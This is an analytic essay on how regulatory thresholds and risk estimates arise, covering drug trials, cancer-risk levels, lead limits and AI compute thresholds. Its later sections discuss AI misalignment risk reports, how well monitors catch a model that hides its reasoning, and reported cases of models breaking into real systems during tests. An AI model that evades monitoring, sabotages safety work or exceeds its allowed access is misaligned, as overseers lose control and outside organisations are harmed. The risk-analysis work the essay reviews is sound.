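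According to Wiki Journal Club, 432 patients received encainide, 323 flecainide and 743 a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 20 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. They kept testing a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths.

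Nobody had manipulated the score, and extra beats do predict death, but they may not cause it. If a damaged heart produces both the extra beats and the higher risk, suppressing the beats won't lower the risk. A drug can also affect the body in ways the score doesn't capture. These drugs made patients worse off, so they must have done something harmful besides suppressing extra beats, but Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs caused the harm.

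### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

Patients can also die because a drug that works is held back until a trial has counted deaths. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up accelerated approval. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a proxy that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. This worked well for HIV, where drugs that lowered the amount of virus in the blood turned out to keep people alive.

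The best-known dispute is over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, which clears plaques of the protein amyloid from the brain. Biogen stopped two identical large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. In the complete data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients had declined slightly faster than those on placebo. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

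In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, because it reduced amyloid. The agency had not asked its advisers to consider approval on that basis, and three of them resigned. The FDA gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, mostly limited coverage to patients in trials, and in 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the confirmatory trial.

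Amyloid has looked like a better proxy since 2021. In a trial of nearly 1,800 people, the related drug lecanemab cleared plaque and slowed decline by 27%, though doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the 0.45-point difference. The FDA did not have that result when it decided on aducanumab in June 2021. By then, several drugs aimed at amyloid had already failed to help patients, so the proxy had more authority than the evidence justified.

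Companies also had little reason to hurry their confirmatory trials while their drugs were on sale. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not get it off the market until 2023. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial generally counts as under way only once it has started enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date.

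Those rules speed up confirmation but do not define what counts as confirmation. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, all granted more than five years earlier. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, but only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial, so the agency evidently accepted another proxy as confirmation for some drugs.

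### Why drug trials earned their authority

The heart-drug trial overturned accepted medical practice, and doctors had good reason to believe it. Chance decided who got the drugs, so the groups differed only by luck and treatment, and statisticians can calculate the effect of luck. If the drugs had made no difference, each of the 89 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, and the probability of 63 or more occurring in the drug group would have been about one in 10,000. The investigators created this randomness themselves, whereas a reactor analyst has to assume that failures are independent.

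Even in a randomised trial, researchers can measure a dozen outcomes and report the best one, unless they name the main outcome and the method of analysis before they see any results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their plans publicly, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatment also improved over those years, which makes further gains harder to find.

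The FDA provides another check by requiring companies to submit individual patients' records, which its statisticians reanalyze. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that implied success. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive. Drug companies supplied the evidence to both, but they could not choose which trials the FDA saw.

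These safeguards support claims about the participants during the trial. A trial of a few thousand patients cannot rule out a rare side effect, and people outside it may be older or sicker.

### The argument over 5%

A drug trial usually counts as a success if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug had no effect. It is not the probability that the drug is useless, which also depends on how many of the drugs companies test are useless.

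Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. Half of the 5% significance threshold covers results in which the drug looks harmful, so a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time.

| Rule | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passes that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 5% | 80 | 23 | 22% |
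| One trial of the same size at 0.5% | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Two trials at 5% | 64 | fewer than 1 | about 1% |

The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, so a useless drug's chance of passing is about one in 1,600. Much of the protection people attribute to the 5% line therefore comes from repeating the trial, which takes twice as many patients. Since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial with other supporting evidence.

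In 2018 a group of 72 researchers proposed a significance threshold of 0.5% for claims of new discoveries. At that threshold, a trial would need about 70% more patients to keep an 80% chance of detecting a working drug. In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane, with more than 800 signatories, went further and called for an end to sorting results into significant and non-significant. Two trials can find the same effect and fall on opposite sides of the line because one was smaller. John Ioannidis, who had long criticised unreliable medical research, replied that without a rule set in advance, people with an interest in the result could interpret it as they liked.

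For scientists weighing a body of evidence, Amrhein and his colleagues have the better argument against significance thresholds. But Ioannidis's defense of thresholds is hard to answer when a regulator faces an applicant who may earn billions from approval. Even then, a threshold restrains the applicant only if the applicant also follows the rest of the trial plan. The better aducanumab trial had a p-value of 1.2%, well under the usual 5% threshold, but the advisers still voted against relying on it because Biogen had stopped both trials early and the other, identically designed trial had failed.

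## How a provisional threshold becomes a standard

In 1925 the British statistician Ronald Fisher called a one-in-20 chance, or 5%, a "convenient" limit for judging a result significant, and researchers, including those who run drug trials, have mostly kept to it since. Many thresholds, numbers that trigger a legal duty or a decision when crossed, start as a figure that somebody picks to get on with the work. Some become standards that few users can explain and that are hard to change.

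### Pulled out of a hat

A lifetime cancer risk of one in a million is probably the best-known threshold in chemical regulation. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced it to a scare over cranberries. Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in the crop, and the US health secretary advised people not to buy cranberries. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels.

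Mantel and Bryan (1961), two of the institute's scientists, replied in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that no experiment could demonstrate absolute safety. Insisting on it could even do harm, because people would then accept a test in which none of 100 mice developed tumors as proof of safety, although the risk could still be as high as 4.5% (at 99% confidence). They proposed that regulators first choose a risk small enough to count as "virtual safety". Their example was one in 100 million, which they called arbitrary. When Kelly asked Mantel how he had chosen it, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

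Showing a risk that small directly would take about 460 million tumour-free mice, so Mantel and Bryan extrapolated. They started from the highest risk that the test left open and followed a deliberately shallow curve down to the target. On this curve, each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail of a normal distribution. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the average, and one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. After a clean test on 100 mice, the dose therefore has to fall by a factor of

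$$10^{5.612-1.695} = 10^{3.917} \approx 8{,}300$$

The FDA needed a number of this kind because the legality of some livestock drugs depended on how sensitive the chemists' equipment was. Congress had banned cancer-causing additives from food in 1958. In 1962 it made an exception for drugs given to livestock, such as the cattle growth promoter DES, if no residue could be found in the meat. A drug could therefore become illegal because somebody had built a better instrument. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks 2019), a memoir by a former FDA scientist, calls the detection limit a de facto safety standard.

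*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, a set of research notes, quotes the FDA's successive notices. In 1973 the FDA proposed to require tests sensitive enough to detect a residue that carried a risk of one in 100 million, a level it described as arbitrary but conservative. In 1977 it relaxed the level to one in a million, because it considered the stricter figure "unduly limiting" and of little benefit to public health. In 1979 it said it wanted the highest level that would not significantly raise the risk of cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outsiders had suggested levels from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA found it hard to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and chose one in a million as the more cautious. The rule became final in 1987.

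On Mantel and Bryan's curve, changing the acceptable risk from one in 100 million to one in a million raises the safe dose only about sevenfold. After a test with 100 tumor-free mice, it goes from 1/8,300 to about 1/1,100 of the tested dose. Rodricks recalls that Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief lawyer, had proposed one in a million together with a different assumption, that risk falls in proportion to dose. That assumption gives a safe dose of 1/45,000 of the tested dose, which is stricter than Mantel and Bryan's original figure. The choice of curve mattered more than the risk level, and no experiment of practical size could show which curve was right.

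### Kelly's search for a justification

In 1991, Kelly, a toxicology consultant, called the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others to ask where the one-in-a-million risk threshold came from. Nobody could point to a document. One official thought the figure was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another said, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions."

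Kelly's conclusion that the figure has no sound basis goes a little too far, since the FDA published its reasons in 1979. But those reasons concerned drug residues in meat, and the FDA had said that its level of "essentially zero" risk was not a definition of acceptable risk. It was a level below which a risk needed no further scrutiny, but other agencies then treated it as the most risk people should have to bear. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is effectively stationary, and then making one mile per hour the speed limit.

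In its 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, the EPA accepted risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million, with one in a million as the "point of departure." Many state and federal cleanup guidelines nevertheless advocated or required one in a million. John Graham, a Harvard risk specialist quoted by Econlib, objected that nobody had seriously suggested applying such a strict level to a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure. The lawyer Jim Turner (2011) reads the 1996 pesticide law as setting a legal maximum of one in a million for cancer risk from residues in food.

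Congress had kept to the original purpose in the Clean Air Act of 1990. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) reports that lawmakers considered using a numerical risk level to set emission standards but in the end used one only to decide which sources deserved further attention. Practice also varied more than the slogan implies. Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions that found agencies actually tolerated a risk of about one in 10,000.

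The FDA's defenders can say that a cut-off for negligible risk need only be convenient. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* argues that the agency had to decide how sensitive the tests must be, because every method has some limit and Congress must have meant the exception to be usable. This is a good defence of the residue rule, because a limit ten times higher or lower would hardly have changed the nation's health. If all 220 million Americans in 1977 had eaten meat at the one-in-a-million limit for life, the residues would have caused at most about three extra cancers a year.

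A cleanup target needs a good justification because the exact number determines how much to spend. If 1,000 people live near a waste site, reducing each person's cancer risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million prevents at most one cancer for every ten sites. Kelly thought cleaning each site might cost several million dollars.

### Lead in children's blood

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets the blood lead level above which doctors and health departments should look for the source of a young child's exposure and follow up with the child. It has lowered this level from 30 micrograms per decilitre in 1975 to 25 in 1985, 10 in 1991, 5 in 2012 and 3.5 in 2021.

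Researchers could measure the harm from lead at the levels in dispute, which nobody can do for a one-in-a-million cancer risk. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found lower IQ scores among Massachusetts schoolchildren who had more lead in their milk teeth, though none had symptoms of poisoning. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies of 1,333 children. IQ fell by about 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter, a range below the CDC's threshold at the time, and by only 1.9 more points between 10 and 20.

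National surveys also showed that children's blood lead averaged about 15 micrograms in the late 1970s, when nearly every child in the country would have exceeded a level of 3.5. After the country phased out leaded petrol and paint, the average fell below 1. In 2012 the CDC accepted that it knew of no safe level and stopped calling its figure a "level of concern". It now uses a reference value to identify the 2.5% of young children with the most lead in their blood, without implying that the rest are safe. The agency planned to recalculate the value every four years, but the first revision took nine.

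The CDC could also change its level more easily because the level is guidance, so changing it didn't take a new law or a fight in court. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has a binding lead rule from 1978. Under the general version, employers must move a worker away from lead once a single test shows 60 micrograms or recent tests average 50. Those numbers had still not changed when California tightened its own rule in 2025. To change them, OSHA has to write a new regulation and be ready to show a significant risk, as the benzene decision requires.

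### A stopgap for AI

Several governments now use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, to decide which developers have special duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, which would take 10,000 chips about four months if each did a million billion operations a second. Developers of models above the threshold had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department.

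The order set $10^{26}$ as a temporary threshold until the Commerce Secretary defined the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary was also to keep those conditions up to date. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the threshold applied only to future models. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

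European negotiators were settling the EU's AI Act at about the same time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, reports that they used the American order as a benchmark. They adopted its unit but set a lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. No existing model exceeded the American threshold, but the European Commission explained that the lower one would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, which were among the best models at the time.

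American states copied the $10^{26}$ figure. California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined $10^{26}$ operations with a computing cost of $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, kept $10^{26}$ and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally used SB 1047's two figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* and Maldonado describe how the state replaced them with California's in March 2026. Illinois then adopted the same definition. The first model to cross the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, was released in February 2025, before California wrote the number into law.

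| Measure | Line (operations) | Main duties above it | Who can move the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | $10^{26}$ | Report training plans, security and test results | Commerce Secretary | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | $10^{25}$ | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission | Duties in force since August 2025 |
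| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Publish safety information and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Legislature, after a yearly review | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Much as in California, plus ownership disclosures | Legislature | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $10^{26}$ | Much as in California, plus outside audits | Legislature | Enacted in 2026 |

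The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes definitions set by statute from those an agency sets by regulation. The three state laws set their thresholds in statute, so changing them takes another vote. New York did, however, give its financial regulator broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU AI Act without new legislation, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

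Congress may override state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would suspend them for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to displace state laws. Maldonado notes that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same $10^{26}$ definition, so this stopgap could return to federal law through state law.

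### How well training compute tracks capability

Training compute is useful as a threshold because a developer knows it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. The FDA intended a similar use for its one-in-a-million risk threshold.

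The relation between training compute and capability has weakened since 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 that January, and it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training R1's base model took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5 from six months earlier. OpenAI had improved GPT-5 mainly in the later stages of training, which at the time used far fewer operations than the first stage. Maldonado adds that reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and training totals leave that out.

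Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed compute threshold. In 2024, Epoch's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which amounts to a tenfold drop in about 27 months. At that pace, a developer in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would have needed only about $10^{25}$ operations to match the performance that required $10^{26}$ when Biden signed his order in October 2023.

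Outsiders can't easily check who is over the threshold either. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch's list had only three models above $10^{26}$ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between the two thresholds. The list very likely misses some, because leading companies publish little about their training runs. It did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose reported ability to find thousands of software flaws led the White House that spring to consider reviewing models before release. The compute thresholds do not measure such abilities.

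Maldonado worries that the threshold will cover too many models, since Epoch projects about 30 notable ones above $10^{26}$ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This seems the smaller problem, because the revenue test limits the heaviest duties to a few rich companies, and most of those duties are publishing and reporting requirements.

Missing a dangerous model would be worse than regulating a harmless one. Newsom gave this risk as a reason for vetoing California's SB 1047 in 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the EU threshold. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but lawmakers dropped the clause. Under the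 law they passed, a small model with dangerous abilities stays outside the rules until the legislature changes the definition.

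## Risk estimates in AI governance

A compute threshold decides which developers have special duties, but it does not measure how dangerous their models are. European rules now ask the developers to estimate that. Regulators have long asked reactor analysts and banks for estimates of this kind, and the results suggest four predictions for AI:

- Summaries will leave out the uncertainty, as the summary of the Reactor Safety Study did.
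- Estimates will be more reliable for comparing two models than for stating how much risk either one carries.
- Developers will produce the figures by which regulators judge them, as banks did with value at risk.
- Estimates will outlast events that contradict them.

### What the European code asks for

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules for these models.

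Signatories have to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, the company builds scenarios of how harm could occur, then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix or a single word such as "moderate".

The company compares the result with risk tiers it has defined itself, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

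Banks had less freedom in 1996 than AI developers have under the Code. The Basel Committee fixed the main settings of the banks' models, and supervisors later counted the days when losses exceeded the models' estimates. AI developers choose the method, the format and the tiers themselves, and nobody can check their estimates by counting catastrophes. But they send their reasoning to the Commission, which can object to it.

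### Proposals for limits in numbers

Some researchers want limits stated as probabilities of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared these risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a few percentage points.

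Koessler and her colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm itself, but much harder to apply reliably. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators had the best claim to set the limits. Their advice gives a risk figure about as much authority as the NRC gave the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities after 1979.

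*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which a system must meet it. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, and that bound would determine whether the system passes. The proposal usefully separates the political choice of how much risk to accept from the technical question of whether a system meets the limit.

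The test, called RoMA, takes an input such as a picture of a road and makes many slightly disturbed copies. For each copy it records how much confidence the system has in its best wrong answer. If these confidences follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a disturbance pushes one above the level $c$ at which the system would make a mistake is

$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

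where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $c$ lies five standard deviations above the mean, $p$ is about one in 3.5 million. A thousand samples without a failure would support a bound of only 0.3%, by the rule of three. The remaining factor of about 10,000 comes from the assumed curve, and a thousand samples cannot show whether the curve holds that far out. Mantel and Bryan's cancer extrapolation depended on its curve in the same way.

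RoMA checks whether the data look normally distributed and transforms them when they don't. Levy and Perl accept that the assumption can still fail, for example when language models receive text with random typing errors. On networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count, RoMA came within 1% of the right answer. It covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, so it suits their case study, a car's automatic braking system, much better than a chatbot that criminals are trying to misuse.

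### Methods borrowed from reactors

Harm from a general-purpose model, like harm from a nuclear reactor, usually comes at the end of a chain of events. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, which are only inputs to a risk estimate. A hacking score, for example, does not show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or how often they would succeed.

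SaferAI, the French research group that produced that paper, also published nine numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimate how far an AI model with a given benchmark score would raise each factor, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range. Because the factors are multiplied, overestimating each one by a fifth roughly doubles the total.

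Factors can also depend on one another. A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies with a diagram, in which arrows run from each event to the events it influences, and a table of probabilities for each event given the events that point to it. Touzet and colleagues recommend such methods because published AI estimates tend to ignore dependencies, which were also the weak point in early reactor studies.

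Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give developers a workbook for assessing risk from start to finish. Assessors work through a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data can't support exact probabilities. The bands reflect this uncertainty, but they widen quickly when estimates are combined. If assessors multiply the estimates for four steps, and each could be off by a factor of ten, the result could be off by a factor of 10,000.

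### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains an unusually detailed risk model, with ratings in words instead of numbers. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It deals with misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that an informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

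Anthropic starts by listing eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, tampering with the training data of later models and copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm that safeguards miss}$$

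| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in some contexts | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

Anthropic gives known misalignment a high probability because it has seen it, and a low harm rating because the cases looked like models trying too hard to finish a task. It considers pervasive misalignment very unlikely because earlier models, trained in similar ways, did not show it, and because models that staff deliberately trained to misbehave were easy to catch. The ratings for safeguards depend on a chain of events in which a misaligned model has to make many attempts, monitors see some of them and flag at least one, and staff then stop the model.

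A developer can plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many its monitors catch. This detection rate is the only input to the risk estimate that resembles a pump's failure rate. Most of the others are judgments based on experience with earlier models.

Nearly all of them also assume that models cannot hide their reasoning or actions well enough to leave no evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so it could act as a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, and safeguards miss a tenth of the harm. The product is 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance that the model can hide what it is doing, in which case the chance of undetected misalignment is 10% and safeguards miss everything:

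$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% \approx 0.6\%$$

The risk is six times higher, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. These numbers are invented, but a reader can't do the same calculation with "low" and "somewhat low".

To estimate the total risk, Anthropic must also claim that its eight pathways cover the important dangers and that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low. Like any list of reactor accidents, the list of pathways may be incomplete. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the pathways involve intended harm, whereas a recent series of failures at OpenAI, which led to the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, did mostly incidental harm.

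According to thezvi, the argument as a whole supported a "very low" rating for risk from the covered pathways. Anthropic rated the risk "low" because it had become more uncertain.

### What "low" told readers

Anthropic therefore did better than the prediction about summaries. It listed the main ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and it raised the headline rating because of its doubts.

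The summary rating left out why the risk was low. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

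Anthropic and its reviewers therefore both rated the risk "low", but for different reasons. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if limited ability keeps it low, it will rise as they improve. A developer that carried the "low" rating over to a more capable model would be giving it too much authority.

The same phrase can also mean very different probabilities to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators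 to publish far more of the evidence behind such claims, so that readers can form their own view.

### Comparing one model with the next

Anthropic has also issued a risk rating of "Very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison with previous models is probably better supported than the "very low" rating, because a company can run the same tests on both models, and many errors in the tests will affect both equally and cancel out. If the newer model is better at recognising tests, the resulting error will not cancel out.

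Similarity to earlier models can also be falsely reassuring. Part of Anthropic's case is that Mythos 5 and Model 2 were trained much like their predecessors, and Boeing similarly relied on the 737 MAX's likeness to earlier 737s. The argument is reasonable for small changes, but it depends on someone judging which changes are small.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards were also strengthened. Nobody can check whether 0.3% is right, but the fivefold rise helps in deciding whether safeguards are worth having. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the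 testing group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

The AI record so far fits the prediction about comparisons but is only a weak test of it, because developers have published few absolute figures that could turn out wrong.

### Who produces the estimates

The prediction that developers would produce the figures used to judge them has come true almost completely. Anthropic defined the thresholds, ran most of the tests, wrote the argument and chose the rating. It also included a review of the argument by its own model, Claude. In the same report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological weapons. According to thezvi, the biological threshold now covers only whether a model could replace scarce human experts, so other routes to a weapon no longer count.

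Outside reviewers provide some check on companies' risk ratings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

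The reviewers work on the developer's terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions. It gave METR far more information for the November work, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers know that evidence is missing. Even this limited review is more than JPMorgan's regulator gave the bank's new risk model in 2012.

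### Whether ratings change after bad news

Anthropic has revised its risk ratings faster than the NRC, which took more than three years to withdraw its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models very low but not fully negligible. Ten months later the company raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised a past rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering that a filter meant to block dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months.

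A lack of known incidents can be weak evidence that an AI system is safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

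The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that model's misalignment was very low, and said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. The break-in happened in testing, so it did not contradict METR's statement. But nobody noticed it in the transcripts for seven months, and any estimate that counts the absence of incidents as evidence depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

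### Public estimates of extinction

Researchers who decline to put a number on today's models often give one for humanity's chances. These are some of the best known:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 2023 | 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 2024 | 10–20% that AI causes human extinction within 30 years |
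| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | 2023–2024 | Below 0.01% |

These estimates measure different things. Christiano's covers the period after powerful AI arrives, Hinton's covers a period starting in 2024, and Amodei's covers bad outcomes short of extinction. Amodei gave his estimate a month before his company rated the misalignment risk from its models very low. The two are consistent because he was talking about all future AI and the company was talking about models it had already deployed. But a reader could easily mistake the company's rating for an estimate of the risk from all future AI.

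All of these are degrees of belief in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and surveys suggest that they are unstable. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. Other respondents were asked only about cases where people had failed to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording of the question affected the answers at least as much as the difference in meaning.

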